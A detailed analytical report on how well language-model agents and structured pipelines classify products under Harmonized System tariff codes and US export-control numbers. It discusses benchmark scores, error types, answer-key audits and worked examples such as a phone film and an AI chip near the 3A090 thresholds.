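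The ACL version's example of harm done by the rules is a GPS collar that keeps a dog inside a virtual fence, but its account of the example contradicts itself. According to the header, the correct heading is 8526, for radio navigation equipment, and the agent found it without the rules but missed it with them. According to the analysis underneath, the agent chose 8526 because of the rules, and the correct heading is 8543, a residual heading for electrical machines. Zhang and colleagues list 8543.70 as the answer key's code for the same item. The example can't support a conclusion about the rules until someone settles which code is right.

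Photographs raised the GPT-5 agent's score from 42.7% to 46.8% and made almost no difference with other models. They can supply facts that the text lacks. In one case, the agent mistook a set of aluminium knife parts for a complete folding knife until the photograph showed that there was no blade. But photographs also mislead. When GPT-5 worked without tools, adding them corrected 6.4% of its answers and turned 6.2% from right to wrong. The researchers removed the photographs from the public dataset, so outsiders should compare new systems with the agent's text-only score of 42.7%.

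WebSailor is an agent framework whose instructions call for long reasoning before each search. It scored 35.4% with long reasoning, 37.3% with moderate reasoning and 40.8% with none. Early reasoning seems to do harm here because it commits the agent to a half-remembered number. In the T-shirt log, WebSailor first recalled a complete code, 6109.90.1050, as the usual one for men's synthetic T-shirts, then searched for that number to confirm it. That code is actually for women's T-shirts. SmolAgents searched for the subdivisions of 6109.90 and found the men's code. For a paint spray gun, WebSailor reasoned its way to a code for simple piston pumps and never searched. The experiment doesn't show that reasoning is harmful once the agent has the tariff text.

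### Why voting did not help

The researchers also ran SmolAgents up to 16 times on each listing and took the most common answer. This produced a negligible improvement.

Voting can correct an error only if the error varies from run to run. If each run had an independent 43% chance of finding the right code on every listing, and the wrong answers were scattered over many other codes, the right code would win nearly every vote among 16 runs and accuracy would rise to almost 100%. If the agent instead gave the same code for a listing in every run, and that code was right for 43% of the listings, voting would change nothing. The actual result is close to this second case. Voting could also leave accuracy about the same by correcting some listings and losing about as many others, but a wrong code would still have to be the agent's most common answer on many listings.

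The errors largely repeat across runs. An agent that assigns a listing to imitation jewellery because it contains the word "bracelet" will probably do so every time. An importer who runs the same system several times and gets the same code therefore has only weak evidence that the code is right. The repetition also helps explain why self-review failed, since the reviewing model is prone to the same errors as the model it checks.

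### Outdated, non-existent and valid but wrong codes

The *HSCodeComp* preprint sorts wrong answers into four types: outdated codes, which have been removed from the tariff; non-existent codes, which were never in it; valid but wrong codes, which are current but belong to another product; and "others", which covers failures such as unreadable answers.

An outdated code can come from a perfectly good source. An agent classified a box of disposable gloves under 4015.19.1010 and cited two rulings on nitrile gloves that used this code. The tariff has since replaced it with 4015.19.1110. A ruling database preserves old decisions with their old numbers, so an agent that copies the code from a ruling has to check it against the current tariff. (The ACL version gives the cut-off date for the test as 30 June 2025 in one place and 30 June 2024 in another, which matters for deciding what counts as outdated.)

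GPT-5 working alone from the text gave 104 outdated codes and 93 non-existent ones, almost a third of its answers. With search, through SmolAgents, it gave 34 and 10. That is a large improvement, but software could have rejected all of these codes anyway, by looking them up in the current tariff. The errors that such a lookup would miss became more common:

| | GPT-5 alone, text only | SmolAgents with GPT-5, text only |
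|---|---|---|
| Correct | 183 | 270 |
| Outdated or non-existent | 197 | 44 |
| Valid but wrong, or other | 252 | 318 |
| Correct among codes not outdated or non-existent | 42% | 46% |

With search, the importer therefore got 87 more correct codes and 66 more wrong ones that would pass the lookup. Among the codes that passed, the agent was right only slightly more often than the model alone.

Valid codes that are wrong for the product are the hardest errors to catch, because they have a duty rate, customs software will accept them, and the model can usually give a reasonable-sounding argument for them. To find the error, someone has to classify the product again, or at least check the facts and notes the argument depends on.

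These arguments can vary widely, as they did for a steel safety cage that a forklift lifts so that people can work at a height. SmolAgents classified the cage as a part of a forklift, in heading 8431, which matches the answer key. Gemini Deep Research classified it under the heading for other articles of steel, on the grounds that it was an optional accessory and not a part. Grok DeepSearch classified it as lifting machinery. Manus classified it as a self-contained work platform because it had four wheels, although the wheels are only for pushing it around. A manager with no training in tariff law could find any of the four explanations convincing.

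An agent can also reach a correct code through poor reasoning. The ACL version presents a butcher's knife with an "imitation wood handle" as a success for the agent, which chose a residual code partly on the grounds that the handle was not rubber or plastic. But imitation wood is very often plastic. Exact-match accuracy counts the answer as fully correct, although the same reasoning could produce a wrong code for another knife.

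### Incomplete and contradictory descriptions

Before HSCodeComp, Gholamian, Romani and colleagues (2024) studied how poor product descriptions affect automatic classification. For *LLM-Based Robust Product Classification in Commerce and Compliance*, they took two public sets of descriptions, one from the Icecat product catalogue and a harder one, WDC-222, from a variety of sources. They had GPT-4 remove words, abbreviate words, or do both, so that "Samsung ALC820 mobile phone case Cover Brown" became "samsung alc820 mob. phone case". They then compared language models with DeBERTa, an older kind of model that they had trained on almost 490,000 unaltered Icecat descriptions.

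| Accuracy | Icecat, original | Icecat, damaged | WDC-222, original | WDC-222, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 98.1% | 66.7% | 70.7% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4 with five similar examples | 98.5% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 91.9% |
| Human annotators (100 items per set) | 76% | 72% | 72% | 67% |

The trained classifier lost about 31 points on both sets, while GPT-4 lost two or three. Marra de Artiñano and colleagues found a similar result when they moved traditional classifiers to unfamiliar data. The human annotators did worse than GPT-4, but they worked without examples. When they had five similar descriptions and only had to choose the closest, they scored 97% and 95% on the damaged items.

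The study used shop categories, such as "Mobile Phone Cases", rather than tariff codes. Gholamian and colleagues also told GPT-4 not to change a description in any way that could alter its category, so the altered descriptions kept the facts that determined the right answer. Removing the word "leather" from a listing leaves a phone case in the same shop category, but its tariff code may depend on that word. The study shows that language models can read abbreviations, but it does not test what they do when a deciding fact is missing.

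HSCodeComp's listings also often contain conflicting facts that affect the code. The glove listing's title mentions nitrile and latex, which are rubber, but its attributes give the material as PVC, which is plastic. The annotators relied on the attributes and chose a plastics code, while the agent relied on the title and chose a rubber code, adding that the gloves would belong in Chapter 39 if they were PVC. A broker who read that note would know to ask the seller. The test marks the answer wrong despite the note, and none of the systems tested could ask questions.

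### Comparison with the tests on rulings

GPT-5 did about equally well on listings and on rulings. On the HSCodeComp listings, without tools or photographs, it scored 56.3% at six digits and 29.0% at ten. On the ATLAS rulings, GPT-5-Thinking scored 55.5% and 25.0%. These differences are within the margins of error. But the products, descriptions and answer keys differ between the tests, so the match may be partly a coincidence. Rulings cover harder products but describe them better, and the two effects may roughly cancel out.

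Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.0% at six digits on rulings but 58.5% on listings, where it was slightly ahead of GPT-5. This gap strengthens the suspicion that many of its replies in the ATLAS test were blank or unreadable.

The ACL version also reports training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 175,000 past rulings. On the listings, it found the right ten-digit code once in 632 attempts (0.16%). The researchers attribute this to the huge number of rare codes. Yet ATLAS, a larger model trained on about a tenth as many rulings, scored 40% on other rulings. The difference may be partly because training on rulings transfers badly to shop listings, but a score this close to zero could also come from a fault in the training or in how the model wrote its answers.

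All the *HSCodeComp* scores are for models from 2025 or earlier. The ACL version appeared in July 2026 but repeats the preprint's results, so its statement that GPT-5 is "currently the only viable backbone" describes a comparison of four models from 2025. A 2026 model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus, scored 75.0% at four digits and 64.2% at six in the system that Zhang and colleagues described in May 2026, compared with 70.9% and 59.8% for the text-only GPT-5 agent. The gain is modest, could be partly chance, and combines the effects of a newer model and a different system. Zhang and colleagues built their system for the Chinese tariff, so it has no score for the American digits, where search had helped the 2025 agents most.

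## Systems that build in the tariff rules, and an audit of the answer key

The agents in the shop-listing tests chose their own searches, and some settled on a code before reading the relevant part of the tariff. Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of steps and supplying the legal text at the step where it applies. Zhang and colleagues describe such a system in detail. They work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a technology company in Nanjing and two Shanghai offices of the Chinese customs administration.

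They first put the Chinese tariff into a form that software can search. They split the section and chapter notes into three types of clause: those that admit goods to a chapter, those that exclude goods and usually name the correct heading, and those that set priorities within a chapter. They also linked each heading to the notes that apply to it. When the tariff changes, usually once a year, they reprocess only the affected chapters.

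### The six stages

One of the HSCodeComp listings offers "50 pcs HD hydrogel film for all phones", in matte, anti-blue-ray, UV and privacy versions. The material is TPU (thermoplastic polyurethane), a flexible plastic. Zhang and colleagues follow this film through their system:

1. The model turns the description into a fixed set of attributes, including material, form and use. For the film, it records TPU, a self-adhesive thin film, and protection of phone screens. It sets aside "matte" and "anti-blue-ray" as marketing terms.
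2. Two search programs look for headings, one by matching words and the other by similarity of meaning. The system merges their results and keeps about forty headings. For the film, these include three plastics headings (39.19, 39.20 and 39.26) and heading 85.17, for telephone parts.
3. The model compares the attributes with the wording of the forty headings, without the legal notes, and keeps about ten. Heading 39.19 covers self-adhesive sheets, film and other flat shapes of plastics. Heading 39.20 covers other sheets and film, and 39.26 covers other articles of plastics. All three stay on the list.
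4. The model ranks the remaining headings again, this time with the section and chapter notes. It can reject a heading because of a single exclusion. It then has to commit to one, giving the arguments for and against and the General Rules that apply, and it passes on its best three. It puts the film in 39.19.
5. The model chooses a subheading under Rule 6. Subheading 3919.10 is for rolls up to 20 cm wide, so the film goes in 3919.90, "other". If the description also settles the national digits, the system gives the full eight-digit Chinese code. Otherwise it stops at six digits and flags the ambiguity.
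6. The system outputs three candidate codes, each with a confidence score, points for and against, the General Rules applied and quotations from the relevant notes.

The merging in stage 2 uses a standard method called reciprocal rank fusion. If a heading $h$ is in position $r_1(h)$ in one list of results and $r_2(h)$ in the other, its combined score is

$$\frac{1}{k + r_1(h)} + \frac{1}{k + r_2(h)},$$

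where $k$ is a constant. Because the formula uses only positions, the two search programs don't need to score headings on the same scale. Zhang and colleagues tried giving the programs different weights, but got more from improving the instructions for the later stages.

The seller's wording, as quoted in the paper, does not mention adhesive. The model added "self-adhesive" in stage 1, presumably because hydrogel phone films usually stick. The guess is reasonable, but heading 39.19 depends on it, and stage 3 scores the headings against the attributes as if they were all facts. A broker would want to confirm with the seller that the film is self-adhesive.

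The heading texts are enough to classify the film. Headings 39.20 and 39.26 cover only "other" goods, so under Rule 1 neither can cover a film that 39.19 already covers. Zhang and colleagues say that the Chapter 39 notes and Rule 3(a), which gives precedence to the more specific description, decide the case at stage 4, but Rule 3 doesn't apply, and the model already had the heading texts at stage 3. The 3D-printing filament from the first section is a better test of stage 4 because its code depends on a definition in the notes, and the system chose the wrong code for it.

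### Scores, and where the errors arise

Zhang and colleagues ran the system on all 632 listings in *HSCodeComp*, using Qwen3.6-plus as the model.

| | First answer matches the key | One of three answers matches the key |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 75.0% (474 listings) | 91.5% (578) |
| Six digits | 64.2% (406) | 78.3% (495) |

The best earlier agent, SmolAgents with GPT-5 and product photographs, scored 72.1% at four digits and 62.4% at six. The new system classified about 19 more listings correctly at four digits and about 12 more at six. If the two scores were independent, the 95% range for the six-digit difference would run from about 3.5 points behind to 7 points ahead, so that lead could easily be luck.

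It is also unclear how much of the score comes from the six stages, because Zhang and colleagues do not report how Qwen3.6-plus does on these listings without them. GPT-5, an older model, scored 60.0% at six digits with photographs but no search and no tariff text, only about four points below the six-stage system. The results are for the seventh version of the system, which added search vocabulary and changed the ranking rules. Zhang and colleagues don't say which products prompted those changes. If those products included the test listings, the scores are too favourable, for the same reason as Harmonize's score on its third attempt at the broker examination.

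The most useful result is a count of where the system went wrong. For each of the 158 listings where its first answer had a different heading from the key, Zhang and colleagues found the stage at which it lost the key's heading:

| What happened to the key's heading | Listings |
|---|---|
| The search did not find it (stage 2) | 35 |
| The model left it off the shortlist (stage 3) | 3 |
| The model dropped it after reading the notes (stage 4) | 16 |
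| The model kept it but ranked another heading first (stage 4) | 102 |
| The final scoring moved it out of first place (stage 6) | 2 |

In 102 of the 158 cases, the model had the key's heading and the legal notes but chose another heading, so better search could not have helped. Search had also made little difference to the GPT-5 agents' choice of heading. A broker who always picked correctly from the system's three headings would match the key 91.5% of the time, so the shortlist is much more useful than the first answer to someone who can choose correctly from it.

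The count assumes the key is right, though. Zhang and colleagues' worked example counts as one of the 158 errors because the key puts the phone film in 3926.90. It is probably also one of the 102, since heading 39.26 was still on the list after stage 3.

### The audit of the answer key

Zhang and colleagues say that language models often misclassify this film under 3926.90 when asked for a code directly. Yet the answer key, which experienced specialists produced, gives the same code. According to the wording of the headings, that code is wrong if the film is self-adhesive. But the specialists had seen the product's web page and may have known that it wasn't.

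To find out how often the answer key was wrong, Zhang and colleagues reviewed all 226 listings where the system's first six-digit code differed from the key's. A second language model gave an initial opinion on each listing, using the Explanatory Notes and the relevant legal notes. It was told to rely only on their text and not on comparisons with other cases. A human expert with customs training then confirmed or overruled the model's opinion and put each listing in one of four groups.

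| Verdict | Listings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The rules favour the system's code | 96 | Running shoes that the key puts in a residual subheading, although another subheading names sports footwear |
| The rules favour the key's code | 34 | The 3D-printing filament |
| Professionals could reasonably disagree | 83 | A speed controller for an electric motor, which could be a motor part or a power converter |
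| The listing or the key has bad data | 13 | Denim jeans that the key classifies as knitted trousers |

Zhang and colleagues then recalculated the system's accuracy, but their arithmetic is wrong. They credit the system with the first and last groups, which gives $406 + 96 + 13 = 515$ correct answers out of 632, or 81.5%, but the published figure is 85.8%. Adding the 83 arguable cases gives 598, or 94.6%, but the published figure is 96.2%. No combination of the four groups produces either published figure. Crediting the system for the 13 listings with bad data is also generous, since a faulty listing doesn't make the system's answer right. Excluding them gives 502 out of 619, or 81.1%.

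Even the corrected figure is probably too high, because the audit covered only listings where the system disagreed with the answer key. Reviewing those can raise the system's score but never lower it. If the key has many errors, the system will have made some of the same ones, and those are among the 406 matching listings that nobody reviewed. For example, if 5% of those 406 codes are wrong, the system loses about 20 correct answers, or about three percentage points.

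The review procedure may also have favoured the system. The expert saw a language model's opinion before giving a verdict, and that model may make the same kinds of mistakes as the one inside the system. The paper does not report how often the expert overruled the model, or whether the expert knew which code came from the system. Zhang and colleagues call the results preliminary, and no second expert checked them.

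The audit also used a different standard from the key. The *HSCodeComp* annotators searched American rulings for similar products, whereas the auditing model had to ignore such comparisons. Countries don't always apply the six-digit codes in the same way. One example given in the audit is HDMI cables, which are in its arguable group. Some of the 96 codes counted against the key may reflect American practice, which an importer in the United States would be right to follow.

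Some of the audit's published explanations contradict its verdicts. For item 569, a bicycle padlock, the system chose 8301.10 and the key has 8301.40. The audit marks the key correct, but its explanation is that 8301.10 names padlocks and 8301.40 is for other locks, which supports the system's answer. The audit also marks the key correct for item 606, a wire-mesh filter basket. According to the explanation, 7326.20 is the better code and the system was wrong to choose 7326.90, but the table lists 7326.20 as the system's answer and 7326.90 as the key's. Someone may have swapped the two codes in both rows. If not, both items belong with those decided in the system's favour.

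Two of the audit's other explanations are hard to reconcile. The audit classifies a replacement carbon filter cartridge as a part of a filtering machine and marks the system's code correct, but it classifies a replacement filter element for a car's air conditioning as a complete filtering apparatus and marks the key's code correct. If the car filter is also a part, neither the system nor the key has the right code for it.

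The audit also disagreed with the key far more often than the earlier check did, in which a senior specialist reclassified about 63 listings and disagreed with one. The audit counts 96 codes against the key, or 15% of all the listings. If 15% of the codes were wrong and the specialist had noticed every wrong one, fewer than one in 2,000 random samples of 63 would contain at most one error. The most likely explanation is that the specialist shared the annotators' habits, or could see their codes, while the audit team read the rules differently. The team behind each check also had an interest in its result.

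Still, the key clearly has some errors. Denim is woven, so jeans do not belong under knitted trousers, and it is hard to justify excluding running shoes from a subheading for sports footwear. The system's true accuracy is therefore probably above 64.2%, but the audit is too weak to show by how much. A better key would also raise the scores of the other systems tested on it. The GPT-5 agent may have given the same answers as the new system for the running shoes and the jeans, so the audit does not show that the new system's small lead is any larger. To settle the question, customs officials would need to classify a random sample of all 632 listings, including those where the system and the key agree, without seeing either answer.

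### Restricting the output to codes that exist

Software can stop the model from writing outdated and non-existent codes, instead of rejecting them afterwards. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction*, using small models that a container terminal could run on a single computer.

Their program stores the valid codes in a trie, a tree in which codes with the same first digits share a branch. Heading 3916, for instance, has three subheadings: 3916.10, 3916.20 and 3916.90. Once the model has written 3916, the next digit can only be 1, 2 or 9, and the program blocks the rest. It does so by adjusting the score $s_v$ that the model gives to each possible next piece of text $v$:

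$$z_v = s_v + m_v, \qquad m_v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v \text{ continues a valid code} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model's probabilities are proportional to $e^{z_v}$, so anything blocked has a probability of zero.

This restriction rules out nearly all possible strings of digits. There are a million six-digit numbers, but only 5,612 subheadings (and 19,738 complete ten-digit numbers), according to USITC's *The 2026 Harmonized Tariff Schedule of the United States (HTS) Item Count* (2026). For any given product, though, the restriction still allows 5,611 wrong subheadings. It would not have prevented the filament error, because 3907.70 is a real code.

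Kim and colleagues tested 11 models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters on descriptions of containers arriving at the port of Busan in South Korea. These are the average scores at six digits:

| Set-up | Match with the key |
|---|---|
| Original models, free output | 14.0% |
| Original models, valid codes only | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuned models, valid codes only | 62.7% |
| The same, with extra training on chapters and headings | 64.0% |

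Without fine-tuning, the restriction lowered the average. It helped models that write numbers one digit at a time, such as Gemma-2-9B, which rose from 21.8% to 31.3%. Other models normally write several digits as a single piece, which the program blocked. One of these, LLaMA-3.1-8B, fell from 11.3% to 1.5%. DeepSeek's small model also did badly, because it was trained to write out its reasoning first and the program allowed only digits.

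Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement. The extra training, which teaches the model to place its representation of a description close to those of the correct chapter and heading and far from others, added only 1.3 points. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to pick a whole code from a flat list, which gave 27.7%. They did not fine-tune the models to write codes digit by digit without the restriction, so the results don't show how much the restriction contributes after training.

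These scores also measure agreement with another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than accuracy in the usual sense. The terminal had no official codes for its containers, so Kim and colleagues had Gemini produce the answer key for both training and testing. They acknowledge that the results show how closely the small models imitate it. Some of Gemini's codes were guesses. One cargo description lists "NECKBONES" without naming the animal, and Gemini treated them as pork. Another lists only Pirelli tyres, which Gemini treated as tyres for passenger cars. The test marked a small model wrong for choosing a different kind of vehicle.

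A study at the computer company Dell, *Domain-Adaptive Small Language Models for Structured Tax Code Prediction* (Nath, Wadhwa and Perez, 2025), instead tested small models on 16,000 records with codes from tax and procurement experts. The researchers trained the models to produce Indian tax codes, which have eight digits for goods and six for services, and restricted the output to valid codes at every level.

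Their best model averaged 70% precision and 61% recall across all codes, with rare and common codes counting equally. Precision is the share of items assigned to a code that belong there, and recall is the share of items belonging to a code that the model assigned to it. So even with valid output guaranteed, about three in ten of the items assigned to a typical code belonged elsewhere. The task was also easier than ordinary classification because Nath and colleagues removed ambiguous and incomplete descriptions from the data and merged all codes with fewer than 100 training examples into a single class.

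### Adding the exclusion notes

A valid code can still violate a legal note, so another design adds the notes to the restriction. *HSGraphAgent* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores the tariff as a network with two kinds of link. One connects each category to its subdivisions, and the other connects a category to the one where goods excluded from it belong.

The model starts at the top of the tariff and chooses one subdivision at a time. After each choice, it checks whether an exclusion applies, and if so it moves to the category named in the exclusion. For example, a processed fish product might first go to Chapter 3, which covers fish, and then move to Chapter 16, which covers prepared meat and fish, because of an exclusion in Chapter 3.

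Xia and colleagues used 450 product descriptions to compare this approach with the same models working either alone or with ordinary retrieval. The scores are for six-digit tariff codes.

| Model | Alone | Best retrieval method | HSGraphAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.9% | 72.2% | 90.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 55.3% | 78.9% | 90.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.6% | 69.6% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.8% | 67.6% | 77.8% |

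Without the exclusion links, DeepSeek's score fell from 90.2% to 66.9%, which is below ordinary retrieval. It also found the right chapter for only 77.6% of the products, compared with 93.4% when it worked alone. When a model chooses one level at a time, a wrong choice near the top leaves only wrong codes below it. The exclusion links let the model leave a wrong branch. Removing the short summaries of what each category covers did about as much harm, lowering the score to 69.8%.

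This legal check depends on a language model's judgment, unlike the check that a code exists. A model extracted the exclusions from the notes. Xia and colleagues describe checking that the codes in those exclusions exist, but they don't describe checking that the model interpreted each condition correctly. During classification, a model also decides whether the condition fits the product. The system can therefore misapply a note, although Xia and colleagues describe its accepted answers as legally valid.

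The 90.2% is not comparable with the 64.2% that Zhang and colleagues report. Xia and colleagues made their own test set, and its descriptions usually give the product's material, use and processing, which often decide the code. DeepSeek-V3.2 found the right heading for 80.2% of these products without any help, while GPT-5 reached about 70% on the shop listings, so their test is probably easier.

HSGraphAgent's advantage over retrieval was also less consistent on a second test, which had 1,231 short descriptions covering every heading. It did better than retrieval with DeepSeek and Kimi but worse with the two weaker models. With GPT-OSS-120B, for example, it found 81.8% of the headings and retrieval found 88.5%. HSGraphAgent is also slower, taking about 25 seconds per product with DeepSeek, compared with 9 for retrieval. That matters little for a single shipment, but a platform with millions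 of listings might use it only for the difficult ones.

### Consensus between several agents

Another approach is to have several agents classify the same product and compare their answers. *Consensus-based Agentic Large Language Model Framework for Harmonized Tariff Schedule Code Classification* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system for Canada's ten-digit codes. The system searches official tariff documents, has the agents vote on each part of the code separately, estimates its confidence, and can pass a product to a person.

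Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 3,300 product records that experts had labelled. Even advanced models had difficulty with exact ten-digit codes, and accuracy fell from the chapter to the last digits. They conclude that classification needs evidence, a measure of uncertainty and human involvement, and should not rely on a single automatic answer.

Voting on each part of the code separately preserves partial agreement. If all the agents choose heading 39.19 but disagree about the subheading, a broker can start from the heading. But it can also produce a code that no agent proposed. Suppose three agents answer 11-22-33, 11-44-55 and 66-22-55. The winning parts make 11-22-55, which may not exist. A system can avoid this by voting on whole codes, or by voting from the top level down and keeping only the agents that chose the winning part at each level.

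Voting among repeated runs of one agent gained almost nothing on the shop listings, because the runs mostly made the same mistakes. Voting among different models might do better. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on this, having run their six stages again with Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model from the same family as Qwen3.6-plus. The two models gave the same heading for 84.2% of the listings and the same six-digit code for 77.4% (489 of 632).

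Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the system does not need a top model. But the two models' agreement does not show how accurate the smaller one is, and they do not report how often it matched the key. The larger model matched the key 406 times, and the two gave different codes for 143 listings. The smaller model could therefore have matched it anywhere from $406 - 143 = 263$ times (42%) to $406 + 143 = 549$ times (87%). Its score is probably not far from the larger model's 64%, but the published numbers don't establish that.

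They do show that the models share many errors. The two agreed on 489 listings, but the larger model matched the key on only 406, so for at least 83 listings both gave the same code and the key had a different one. Independent models would agree much less often. If the larger model is right with probability $a = 0.642$, the smaller with probability $b$, and their errors are independent, the chance that they give the same code is at most

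$$ab + (1-a)(1-b),$$

which can't exceed 64.2% for any value of $b$. The actual figure was 77.4%. The two models come from the same developer and went through the same six stages, so a pair from different developers might overlap less, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

A broker who reviewed only the 143 listings where the two models disagreed would have checked 23% of the products and missed at least 83 of the larger model's 226 mismatches with the answer key.

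## Export control numbers: a small trial and a laboratory tool

Export control has no public collection of labelled cases comparable to the customs rulings. Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues (2025) list this lack of data among the field's main gaps in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening*. The direct evidence on ECCNs is one trial with a few questions and one tool with no published results. Alotaibi and colleagues' larger test covered a different question: whether British controls apply to a research project at all.

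### How an exporter finds the ECCN

An exporter must first determine which agency's rules apply. The State Department controls weapons and other military items through the United States Munitions List. If that list describes an item, even in a catch-all paragraph, the exporter does not need to check the Commerce Control List, according to BIS's *Commerce Control List Order of Review*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls some nuclear items.

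For everything else, the exporter uses the item's general characteristics to pick a likely category and product group. Two sets of entries take precedence, even if an ordinary entry also describes the item. The "600 series" covers military items that used to be on the Munitions List, and the 9x515 entries cover spacecraft and related items. In these sets, the exporter first checks the paragraphs that name particular items, then the catch-all paragraphs for unnamed parts "specially designed" for the listed equipment. If neither set covers the item, the exporter reads the ordinary entries from the beginning of the product group. If no entry in any category fits, the item is EAR99.

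The legal definition of "specially designed" has two parts, which practitioners call catch and release. An item meets the definition if it satisfies either of two catch criteria and no release provision applies. This can differ greatly from the ordinary meaning. For example, a note in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the online text of the regulations, classifies scope mounts as EAR99, even though a mount made for a rifle seems specially designed for it. Some entries use the phrase to exempt items, and in those cases the exporter does not need the release provisions.

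The list puts many defined terms in quotation marks. Double quotation marks mean the term is defined in Part 772 of the regulations, and single ones mean it is defined in the entry itself. According to a warning in the eCFR, terms without quotation marks may also be defined, so a model that looks up only the marked terms can miss definitions.

An item's classification can depend as much on numbers as on words. A detachable magazine specially designed for a semi-automatic rifle belongs in paragraph 0A501.x if it holds 16 or fewer rounds, in 0A501.d if it holds 17 to 50, and on the Munitions List, which a different agency administers, if it holds more than 50. A kit of firearm parts takes the classification of its most tightly controlled part, so the tariff habit of classifying a kit by the part that gives it its essential character can mislead.

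### A chip near the threshold

ECCN 3A090 covers advanced chips of the kind used to train AI models. The thresholds below come from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprinted the entry in February 2025. They depend on two quantities:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}, \qquad \text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{applicable die area in mm}^2}.$$

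TPP stands for total processing performance. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate computations per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Datasheets normally count that as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the speed printed on the datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip handles several sizes, its TPP is the highest value that results, and if it has several processing units, their TPPs add up.

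A chip belongs in 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 5.92. It belongs in 3A090.b if its performance density is below 5.92 and it has either a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

Suppose a manufacturer sells a data-centre chip with a die area of 800 mm². Its brochure gives a speed of 280 teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) at 16 bits, and 560 "with sparsity", a technique that skips multiplications by zero. The entry requires the figure without sparsity.

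| Reading of the brochure | TPP | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 280 × 16 | 4,480 | 5.6 | 3A090.b |
| Speed with sparsity: 560 × 16 | 8,960 | 11.2 | 3A090.a |
| Wrong bit length: 280 × 8 | 2,240 | 2.8 | Neither paragraph |

Someone who doubled the brochure's 280 because the formula contains a 2 would also get 8,960. Using the wrong bit length is more dangerous, because the chip then falls outside both paragraphs. It might instead be classified under 3A991, a lower-tier electronics entry that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons.

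The die area can change the result too. Only logic dies with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors count towards it. If 80 of the 800 mm² were a memory die, the density would be 4,480 / 720, or about 6.2, and the chip would belong in 3A090.a at the same speed.

The classification depends on the chip's intended market as well as its measurements. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 falls outside both 3A090.a and 3A090.b if the manufacturer neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. The same silicon sold only as a gaming product would therefore be in neither paragraph.

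A language model could leave all this arithmetic to a calculator. It is harder to pick the right numbers from a page of similar ones and to notice when one is missing.

The example also shows why a test has to score more than the five characters of the ECCN. The answer 3A090 doesn't distinguish between the two paragraphs, although their licence requirements differ. Servers and other products that contain such chips raise the same problem. In October 2023 BIS added paragraphs ending in .z to nine other ECCNs to identify these products (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). If a model answers 5A992 for a product in 5A992.z, all five characters are correct, but the answer doesn't show that the product contains an advanced chip.

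### The licence is a separate question

An ECCN describes the item. Whether an exporter needs a licence also depends on where the item is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, changed the licence requirements for chips without changing their ECCN. Under the February 2025 text, 3A090.a chips needed a licence for every destination. The new rule removes that worldwide requirement, which BIS had never enforced. It keeps requirements for certain country groups and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter meets reporting conditions.

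The rule also covers data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a United States arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 2,700 of the chips in the example. A data centre that takes on such customers later may need a licence for chips that have not moved. Datasheets don't list a data centre's customers, so a test that asks a model whether an item needs a licence measures something different from one that asks for the ECCN.

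The separation is not perfect, because a chip factory or packaging company that exports certain advanced chips must presume that they are in 3A090.a unless it can show otherwise, for instance with a datasheet from an approved designer. Other exporters don't have to presume this. The February 2025 wording is also hard to apply literally. Two paragraphs let a factory overcome the presumption if the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, but a later paragraph seems to apply it to chips below the same number, probably because of a drafting error.

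The November rule also deleted ECCN 4E091, which covered AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A language model trained on the earlier list could still give that code, just as models gave outdated tariff codes in the shop-listing tests.

### The trial by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

In 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on some classification questions. The model had one tool, "ecfr", for looking up the federal regulations. IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* describes the results as promising but preliminary. The researchers looked for patterns in the answers and did not calculate an accuracy rate.

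Some of the answers required several steps. In one, the model combined an entry on the Commerce Control List with a definition from Part 772. In another, it worked out what an item was from a physical description of some of its components. It also converted units correctly. The order of review and the chip formula require these skills.

In other cases, the model succeeded because it recognised the product. It identified an NVIDIA Vera Rubin board, which holds AI chips, from a photograph alone. It also recognised a lithography machine made by ASML, the Dutch chip-equipment company, from its name and model number, and correctly concluded that the machine was export-controlled. The researchers had mistyped the model number and the model apparently did not search the web, so it probably knew the machine from its training. Both products are famous, so these successes are weaker evidence that the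 model could classify a valve or sensor from a small manufacturer, for which it would have to find the technical facts and apply the entry to them.

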